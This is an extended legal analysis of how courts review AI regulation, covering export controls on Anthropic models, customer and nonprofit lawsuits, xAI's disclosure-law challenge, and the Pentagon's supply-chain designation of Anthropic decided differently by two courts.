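A designation can be final without ordering anyone to do anything. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), officials told a peat-mining company that its land contained federally protected waters. The company then had to apply for an expensive permit or risk heavy penalties, so the Supreme Court let it sue. A formal finding that a model is covered would probably be final too, if it triggered duties backed by penalties. A bad score in a government test probably wouldn't be, and neither would an informal request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

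Delay is harder to challenge. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court said that judges can force an agency to act only when the law requires it to take a specific step. A developer could enforce a 30-day deadline that Congress had written into a statute, but not the 30 days in Executive Order 14409.

When deciding whether a measure can be challenged, EU courts look at its legal effect and largely ignore its title. In 1981 the Court of Justice refused to let IBM challenge the Commission's preliminary objections in an antitrust case, because they were only a step towards a decision. A provider accused under the AI Act would likewise have to wait for the decision that fines it. It could probably challenge a "request" to withdraw a model, since it would risk a fine by ignoring the request.

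### When Congress has closed the court

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the June letter, exempts the Commerce Department's "functions" under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers the sections on judicial review and on notice and comment for new rules. A company that receives an export order therefore can't use the ordinary arguments that the order was unreasonable, badly explained or unsupported by evidence.

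The US Commerce Department accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and other equipment to buyers in France and Pakistan without the required licences, and FedEx paid $500,000 to settle. FedEx, which handles about 15 million packages a day, then sued, arguing that the department had no power to punish a courier for shipments the courier didn't know were illegal.

The government replied that no court could hear the case. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gives for most suits over agency decisions. The government argued that it keeps its immunity if export controls are exempt from that Act. Judge Bates (2020), in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, rejected this argument because immunity doesn't protect officials who exceed their legal powers. People had sued officials on that ground long before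 the Act. In 1902, a school of "magnetic healing" won a Supreme Court case against a postmaster who had stopped its mail.

FedEx still lost. On appeal, Judge Millett (2022) explained in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* that this kind of claim, called *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), has three conditions. Congress must not have expressly ruled out all judicial review, there must be no other way to get the question reviewed, and the agency must have plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. An ordinary mistake of law or fact isn't enough. Millett quoted an earlier court that called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. The Supreme Court used the same phrase in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), in refusing to let opponents of a nuclear-waste site bypass the limits on who could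 challenge its licence.

A second case shows how much discretion this leaves the government. In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, China, on a list of buyers that generally can't receive US exports, because it believed the company used forced labour. The statute requires the department to list threats connected with matters such as weapons and terrorism, and the company argued that human-rights abuses weren't among them. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, relied on a catch-all clause that lets the department take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute unless another law prohibits it. He also doubted that a court could hear an *ultra vires* claim that an agency had broken its own regulations.

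These rulings weaken several of the best arguments against the June letter:

- Lutnick may have stretched the regulation on military intelligence users by covering everyone abroad, but on Katsas's view a court might not be able to hear that complaint at all.
- He also skipped the interagency process that the statute on emerging technologies seems to require. This is the more promising argument because Congress wrote the condition. The government would answer that nothing in the statute forbids a control without that process, and that the catch-all clause allows it.
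- Critics say the House would not have passed the Remote Access Security Act if the department already had power over remote use. Changji Esquel made the same kind of argument about a pending bill on human rights. Katsas replied that a bill Congress hasn't enacted can't create a clear legal limit.

Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. Bates rejected FedEx's claim that the export rules violated due process after asking only whether they had a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. A developer that received no notice or evidence would have a stronger claim, because it would be challenging the procedure rather than the wisdom of the rule. The company in *Ralls*, the wind-farm case, won on that basis even though a statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself.

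Where a company sues may also matter. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, 22 states and the District of Columbia challenged rules that moved control of files for 3D-printed guns from the State Department to the Commerce Department. They complained, among other things, that the Commerce Department had added an important provision after public comment had closed. Judge Nelson (2021), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court on the West Coast, accepted the immunity argument that Bates had rejected. He called the department's export-control functions "in effect, judicially unreviewable". The states hadn't brought an *ultra vires* claim, so a later panel could still allow one. But a company that sued in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters, would have to overcome that language, while in Washington, D.C., it could rely on the FedEx ruling.

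Congress exempted export controls from court challenges when the controls mostly concerned goods, technical data and named foreign buyers. It could allow challenges to orders that restrict an AI model in the United States and keep the exemption for all other export controls.

### Who may sue, and for how long

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23, 2026, 11 days after the shutdown, it sued the government in Washington. Legion alleged in its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

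Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported its argument that the order went beyond what the export-control statute, the Administrative Procedure Act and a separate law on economic emergencies allow. The emergency law bars the president from restricting "informational materials" such as books and films, and Legion argued that this exception covers a chatbot and its answers. Harvard Law Review called the point arguable. The government could reply that Lutnick hadn't used the emergency law.

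Legion probably had standing. Because of the order, Anthropic had withdrawn a service that Legion paid for, so a judge wouldn't have to guess at the cause of the loss, unlike in *Murthy*, the case about social media posts. A recent Supreme Court decision also strengthened Legion's position. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Court let fuel producers challenge the federal approval of California's car-emission rules because the rules, though they applied to carmakers, predictably reduced demand for fuel.

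A customer would have more trouble challenging a regulator's decision in the EU. Someone who isn't the addressee of a decision must usually show that it affects them individually, and the Court of Justice has interpreted this requirement strictly since *Plaumann* (1963). In that case, it rejected a clementine importer's challenge because anyone could go into that business. A chatbot customer would face the same difficulty because anyone can subscribe.

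The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

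If Legion had continued, the government would have argued that the case was moot, meaning that a court could no longer do anything useful for the plaintiff. US federal courts must dismiss moot cases, but Legion could have tried two exceptions.

The first applies when a defendant voluntarily stops doing what the plaintiff complained about. The defendant must then show that it can't reasonably be expected to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American off its No Fly List and declared that it wouldn't put him back based on the information it currently had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the government hadn't ruled out listing him again if he did the same things in the future. Lutnick promised less than that, because he expressly kept the right to reimpose the controls. The government could answer that it lifted them because Anthropic had improved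 its safeguards, and that a new order would rest on new facts.

The second exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must end too soon for a court to finish the case, and there must be a reasonable chance that the same plaintiff will face it again. In *Kingdomware v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court considered two years too short, so 18 days would easily qualify. Legion would have found the other condition harder to meet, because it would have needed to show that the government was likely to again cut off a model Legion depended on, for similar reasons. Anthropic could have shown this more easily, because it makes the models and any new order would go to it.

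Once a small company has its service back, it has little reason to pay lawyers to argue that its case isn't moot, particularly when it probably can't recover its losses from the government. So a regulator can issue a doubtful order, lift it within a month and never have to defend it. EU courts have more freedom to hear such cases. In *Wunenburger* (2007), the Court of Justice held that a person can still have an interest in challenging a measure that is no longer in force if the same illegality might recur. Congress can't make US federal courts decide moot cases, because the Constitution forbids it, but it could require an administrative tribunal to rule on every emergency order, including those the agency has lifted.

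### Suing the developers instead

People who think regulators are too lenient have also sued AI companies directly. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. They want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

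No regulator has imposed such a ban. US courts rarely let anyone sue an agency for failing to act, so the nonprofits sued the companies under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an order against a business practice that breaks another law or, sometimes, is merely unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI, and quotes the companies' executives on the dangers. When the suit became public, no company had responded and no court had ruled.

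The nonprofits have a better chance of establishing standing in California's state courts than in a federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation can't create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. California's law requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property, but in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's highest court counted the staff time a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss. The association had to show that the work served its existing mission and wasn't just preparation for the lawsuit.

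Winning will be much harder. No statute bans superintelligence, so the plaintiffs have to show that building it violates some other law or is unfair in the legal sense. California judges can also decline cases that would require them to make complex economic policy, as an appeals court did in 2001 in a dispute about how a health insurer paid for hospital care. An order would also have to be clear enough for the companies to obey. To ban "more capable" models, the judge would have to choose a baseline and a way to measure capability without a regulator's testers or public comment.

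As a procedure, though, the lawsuit compares well with the June letter. The companies know the allegations, can answer them before a final order, and can appeal, and the public can read the complaint.

### How closely the judge looks

Judges review some parts of a decision more closely than others, and the differences between legal systems are large.

| Type of case | What the law means | Whether the model is dangerous | What a winning developer gets |
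|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US review | The judge decides | The agency needs evidence and a reasonable explanation | Usually annulment, and the agency can try again |
| US export order | The agency wins unless it is plainly wrong | Hardly reviewed, except through constitutional claims | An order against enforcement |
| EU restriction | The court decides | The court checks the evidence but allows for technical judgement | Annulment |
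| EU fine | The court decides | As for a restriction | Annulment, or a different fine set by the court |

*Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that ended courts' deference to agencies on what statutes mean, widened the difference between ordinary review and *ultra vires* review (the first two rows). In 2022, when agencies won ordinary cases if their interpretation was reasonable, Judges Millett and Katsas both held that *ultra vires* review was even more favourable to the government. A court in an ordinary case would now look for the best reading of "export", but in an export-control case it would probably still ask only whether the department's reading was obviously wrong.

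Katsas also gave the government extra deference because the statute concerned national security and foreign policy. *Loper Bright* didn't settle whether courts may still do that. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down tariffs the president had imposed under the economic emergency law. The Court interpreted the law for itself, although the government had stressed foreign affairs, and that helps a developer who disputes a statute's meaning.

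Taking a regulator to court doesn't help much when the dispute is about danger. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market. The justices gave substantial weight to the government's prediction that China might use the app to collect Americans' data. An official who predicts that foreign spies will use a model to break into power stations can expect similar deference.

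A judge who accepts the agency's prediction can still examine how the agency got from that prediction to its order. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), a regulator had repealed a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, because it thought the seatbelts wouldn't work well. The Supreme Court overturned the repeal because the regulator had never considered simply requiring airbags. An agency that banned a model without considering a release to vetted customers could lose for the same reason. The developer would need to have suggested such a release before the decision or show that it was an obvious option.

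In the EU, the court decides questions of law but allows the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions. Under *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the judges must still check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and supports the conclusion. A provider could use this test to challenge a hacking evaluation that did not compare its model with others.

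For fines under the AI Act, the EU courts also have "unlimited jurisdiction", so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the Commission fined a provider €300 million for weak security and a late incident report, and the court found only the late report proven, it could cut the fine to €20 million itself. It can't rewrite a decision to withdraw a model. If the court thought the Commission should have limited the model to business users instead, it could annul the decision as disproportionate, but the Commission would have to draft the replacement.

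### Challenging the rule itself

A developer can also challenge a law in court before anyone enforces it. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued California over Assembly Bill 2013 in December 2025, a few days before the law took effect. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from, roughly how many items there were, and whether they included copyrighted or personal material.

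xAI made three constitutional arguments. It said the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets without compensation, force it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and leave it unsure how much detail to publish. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the law would expose any of them. He also thought the law asked for facts about datasets and not for the company's opinions. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California has asked that court to uphold the refusal, arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

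In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the law forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects rather than report facts. The state has a stronger case on training data, because the size and source of a dataset are facts.

Judging by these two cases, a law requiring developers to report a model's training compute, test scores and security incidents is fairly safe from legal challenge. A law requiring them to explain which risks they consider catastrophic is closer to the one that failed, though a court might accept it as part of regulating a dangerous product. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by defining the catastrophic risks itself and requiring companies to report only what they do about them.

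The timing of xAI's suit also has a disadvantage, because California hadn't demanded any particular fact from the company and xAI had to argue about what the law might require. A developer that waits for a specific demand can show the judge which secret is at stake, but it may face a penalty if it refuses to comply and then loses in court.

### What the judge can order

A developer usually needs a court order in the first few days. In an ordinary US case, the Administrative Procedure Act lets the judge postpone the agency's decision during the lawsuit. That section of the Act doesn't apply to export controls, so Legion said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would order officials not to enforce the decision. The test is similar to the one for postponement, and the plaintiff must show that it will probably suffer irreparable harm. Lost income doesn't normally count if the company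 can recover it later, but many courts count it when the government's immunity prevents recovery or when the company might not survive.

An injunction for Legion might not have helped anyone else. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. So a judge could have ordered the government to let Anthropic serve Legion and its Canadian programmers while every other customer stayed cut off. Annulling the whole order would have helped every customer, which gives them another reason to want ordinary review back, though *CASA* left open whether courts can still annul agency decisions for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

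In the EU, a regulator's decision stays in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspends it. To get a suspension, a company must show irreparable harm, and the court rarely treats financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A startup with one product might get a suspension that Google couldn't, even if Google lost far more money.

A US judge who finds a serious error normally annuls the decision and returns it to the agency, which may reach the same result. In 1943, the Supreme Court rejected an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission because the commission's legal reasoning was wrong. The commission issued essentially the same order with different reasoning, and the Court upheld it in 1947. But the agency can't simply have its lawyers invent better reasons. In a 2020 case about immigrants who had arrived as children, the Supreme Court explained that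 the agency must either expand on its original reasons or make a new decision.

The judge can also return a decision to the agency without annulling it. In *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), a federal appeals court weighed the seriousness of the agency's error against the disruption that annulment would cause. If a model might help attackers, a judge could leave the restriction in place for 14 days while the agency answers the developer's objection. But if the judge sets no deadline, the developer may win the case and still be restricted for months.

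### Making the regulator sue

In most of these cases the agency acts first, and the developer has to go to court to show that the agency was wrong. A legislature can instead require the agency to ask a judge to impose a restriction. The agency then has to prove its case, and the judge hears witnesses from both sides instead of reviewing the agency's file.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission already works this way for the most urgent dangers. If it thinks a product is "imminently hazardous", it has to ask a federal court to seize the product or order the company to act. The Constitution requires the same approach for some fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must sue in court, where the defendant can have a jury, to fine someone for fraud. An AI regulator would probably have to do the same to fine a developer for lying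 to investors or customers about its tests. It's less clear whether the ruling covers a fine for failing to run a test.

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in an emergency can do so without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. If the law had required officials to get such an order in June, they could have taken Amazon's report to a judge on the afternoon of June 12. The first 14 days would have ended on June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Before then, the government would have had to produce evidence to keep the restriction, and Anthropic could have responded to it.

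The approach has drawbacks. A judge with no technical adviser may be slow to understand a hacking evaluation, and might refuse a necessary order. A small agency can't bring many cases against companies with large legal teams, so it may settle for little or do nothing. Officials may also go back to private requests, which no judge sees.

The standard of proof in US civil cases normally requires plaintiffs to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. As with emergency orders, this would be too demanding if the agency had to prove that the disaster itself would happen. The statute should instead require the agency to prove that a risk of a stated size exists, and let the judge decide whether the evidence shows it.

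## One designation before two courts

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded its Claude models from military systems. This was a procurement measure, not a safety rule, and the department never argued that Claude was too dangerous for the public to use. But a safety order would raise many of the same questions: whether the company fits a legal definition, whether officials took the steps the law requires, and whether the company had a fair chance to answer.

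The designation led to two full rulings, whereas no judge ruled on the June export letter. The department had based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other. A government choosing its own suppliers usually has more freedom than a regulator restricting a product, so a developer challenging a safety order might do better than Anthropic did in the case it lost.

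### From a contract dispute to a designation

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It also states that, while those terms were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

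In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

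Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate the company. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

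### The two statutes

In 2010, Congress wrote what is now section 3252 of title 10 because it feared that suppliers might hide malicious code in military systems. Section 4713 of title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives all executive agencies a similar power to exclude suppliers. Both sections require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available.

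| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to reply, which the agency can postpone if the matter is urgent |
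| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

"Adversary" suggests an enemy, and "subvert" suggests secrecy. But "any person" and "manipulate" could also describe a supplier that openly controls its own product.

Lin thought Congress had left notice out of section 3252 because most targets would be foreign enemies without constitutional rights. The section relies instead on checks inside the government. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and tell Congress which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they wouldn't work. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence.

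A company that sues in a district court can use the Administrative Procedure Act and can appeal if it loses. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under section 4713, a company instead petitions the D.C. Circuit directly and has 60 days from the notice to do so. Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9.

### Why Anthropic won in California

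Lin ruled on August 27 that the department should have heard from Anthropic before acting. Damage to a company's reputation doesn't by itself trigger the Fifth Amendment's right to due process. But the government had also taken away Anthropic's right to compete for federal work, and the two injuries together were enough. Lin then applied the *Mathews* test and found a serious risk of error because the department had misunderstood how Claude works.

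The department's risk assessment warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't contradict, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. To change the model, it has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic could easily have explained this in a written reply.

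Lin saw no urgency that justified acting first, since the department decides when to install each new version of Claude. Officials also did not seem to need secrecy, because they later filed the entire record on the court's public docket. She relied partly on *Hesai*, a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. It held that the department should have given a company notice and the unclassified evidence before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

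The department had also skipped steps required by section 3252. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measures were available, but neither the record nor his six letters to congressional committees discussed any. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove it. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, rather than from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, and Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

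The government conceded these procedural errors but called them harmless. Lin replied that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. Hegseth was committed to his decision, but he might have changed his mind if he had known more about the technology.

Even if the procedure had been perfect, Anthropic would have fallen outside the definition in section 3252. Lin read the section as covering hidden acts such as sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The department no longer trusted Anthropic and feared it might poison a future model, but there was no evidence that Anthropic planned to, and many other software suppliers could do the same.

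Michael's four-page memo contained the government's whole rationale. He wrote it on March 2, three days after Trump's order and Hegseth's post and one day before the formal designation. Two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging therefore came before anyone had written down the reasons for them.

The reasons also changed. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he mentioned only the risk from new versions. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he had written to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that national security was a pretext. The email wasn't in the agency's record, but she considered it under an exception for evidence of bad faith.

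### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic also argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speaking publicly. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same action without that speech.

Anthropic had unusually direct evidence. Hegseth accused the company in a post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was reason enough. Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for two years and no official had called them a security risk.

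The government's best evidence was probably Hegseth's ultimatum. Two days before Amodei's public refusal, he threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the term. This suggests the contract mattered a good deal. But the ultimatum followed weeks of press coverage of the dispute, and a wish to change suppliers doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

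That ban on commercial dealings was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute allowed it, but asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth hadn't meant what he wrote. Lin treated the post as a final agency action because it came from the head of the department and took effect immediately. A regulator therefore can't necessarily avoid judicial review by announcing a restriction on social media instead of issuing a formal order.

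### What Anthropic lost in the case it won

Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic had mentioned some procurement statutes in passing, but breaking a statute isn't automatically a constitutional violation. The company also hadn't shown that the president had no power of his own to give the order.

Anthropic also lost some claims against individual agencies. Lin found that nine agencies, including the Defense Department and the Treasury, had violated a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. Five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had started to cut off Claude, but the record didn't show a final decision. Four more defendants, including the Federal Reserve's board, had done nothing.

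The judgment entitled Anthropic to have the designation annulled and the wider bans blocked by injunction, but it did not require the department to buy Claude.

### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, who had also written the *Changji Esquel* ruling on export controls, wrote for the majority.

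Anthropic argued that this statute, too, was aimed at hostile actors. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "decline to grant or allow". On those definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse a task manipulates the product to deny a function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

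This also disposed of Anthropic's point that it had no remote switch, because the company would still shape Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department couldn't be expected to use AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin had considered the same risk but thought the department's tests and its control over installation were adequate protection.

The majority interpreted the statute independently but gave the department "more deference" on whether the risk was real, because that question involved national security. It found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. It also let Hegseth make "a clean break" rather than examine each contractor's use of Claude, although the statute requires a finding about less intrusive measures.

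The two courts also read the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin found that in one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem. The department was also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Lin pointed out that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

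The D.C. Circuit held that any error in notice was harmless. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. The court reasoned that since the company had "already mounted a failed challenge", an earlier challenge wouldn't have helped. It also held that the need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic after the exclusion.

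On speech, the majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. The disagreement with Lin may arise partly because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the ban on commercial dealings, which look much more like punishment than a decision to change suppliers. The difference between the statutes can't explain the disagreement, because both courts were applying the same Constitution.

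Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" alongside the terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that under a broader reading, the supplier that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being deemed a national security threat itself.

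The majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010. There is also a practical argument for it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military faces uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. A commander whose AI system refuses a task has the same problem whether the developer is a saboteur or objects on moral grounds.

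But the definition then covers almost every AI developer. If a company trains its model not to write malware, and the department wants malware for a lawful operation, the company has manipulated its product so as to deny a function. Agencies would still have to find that exclusion was necessary, but the majority's deference makes that requirement fairly easy to meet.

### 206 days

| Days after March 3 | Date | California case (§ 3252) | D.C. case (§ 4713) |
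|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | March 9 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions |
| 16 | March 19 | | The department sends its supporting materials |
| 23 | March 26 | Lin grants a preliminary injunction | |
| 36 | April 8 | | The court refuses a stay but speeds up the case |
| 77 | May 19 | | The court hears argument |
| 92 | June 3 | | Hegseth refuses to reconsider |
| 177 | August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic | |
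| 206 | September 25 | | The court rules for the government |
| 224 | October 13 | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

The interim rulings mattered about as much as the final ones. In March, Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the two wider bans. In April, the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 exclusion in force. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department had told its staff in early March to remove Claude within 180 days, and that period ended about three weeks before the court's final ruling.

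Neither case is necessarily over. The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Anthropic has asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

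For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Other agencies can use Claude, and military contractors can buy it for unrelated work.

### What drafters can learn from the split

An agency with two overlapping powers can designate a company under both, and the company then has to win two cases to have the designation fully removed. If each case were an independent coin toss, the company would succeed only a quarter of the time. A statute on frontier models could require the agency to name a single legal basis for each restriction, or let one court hear every challenge to it.

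The definition probably did the most to change the result. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. A safety statute shouldn't require a bad motive, because a model that helps attackers is dangerous even if its developer means well. But the statute needs some other limit to keep officials from using it in a contract dispute. It could provide that a developer's openly stated terms of use are not in themselves a risk.

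The required findings helped Anthropic when they were specific enough for a judge to check. Section 3252 required Hegseth to explain to Congress which alternatives the department had considered, and Lin could see that his letters contained no such explanation. A bare finding that no alternative was available is much easier to write and defend. The statute should therefore require the agency to name the main alternatives and explain why it rejected each. It should also specify who writes the risk assessment and exclude anyone negotiating with the company.

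The D.C. Circuit's ruling on notice gives agencies a poor incentive, because an agency can act without notice, reject the company's objections afterwards, and then cite the rejection as proof that earlier notice would have made no difference. Hegseth reviewed his own decision three months after announcing on X that it was final. A statute could provide that a later review makes up for missing notice only if a different official conducts it within a few days.

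The choice of court affects both speed and evidence. Sending a case straight to an appeals court saves a stage, but the D.C. Circuit ruled 29 days after Lin did. A district judge can take sworn evidence about the technology, and Lin used such evidence to establish what Anthropic could do to a model already in use. If Congress prefers a single appeals court to keep rulings consistent, it could let that court send disputed technical questions to a trial judge or an independent expert, with a deadline for the answer.

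## How current laws and proposals measure up

California and New York let officials fine frontier developers through the courts, but don't let them stop a model. The main bill in Congress would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model before holding a hearing. Companies and policy advocates have proposed several other designs.

### State laws with fines but no power to stop a release

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Section 22757.13 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Section 22757.15 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue to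 collect them, so a developer gets a court hearing before it pays.

One duty comes close to limiting releases. A developer that promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of danger breaks the law if it releases one. But the developer chooses what to promise and can change the promise later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also small, since a developer that earns $20 million a day from a model earns that much in 72 minutes.

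New York's RAISE Act, in article 44-B of the General Business Law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. As under SB 53, the state's Attorney General has to sue for these fines. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition.

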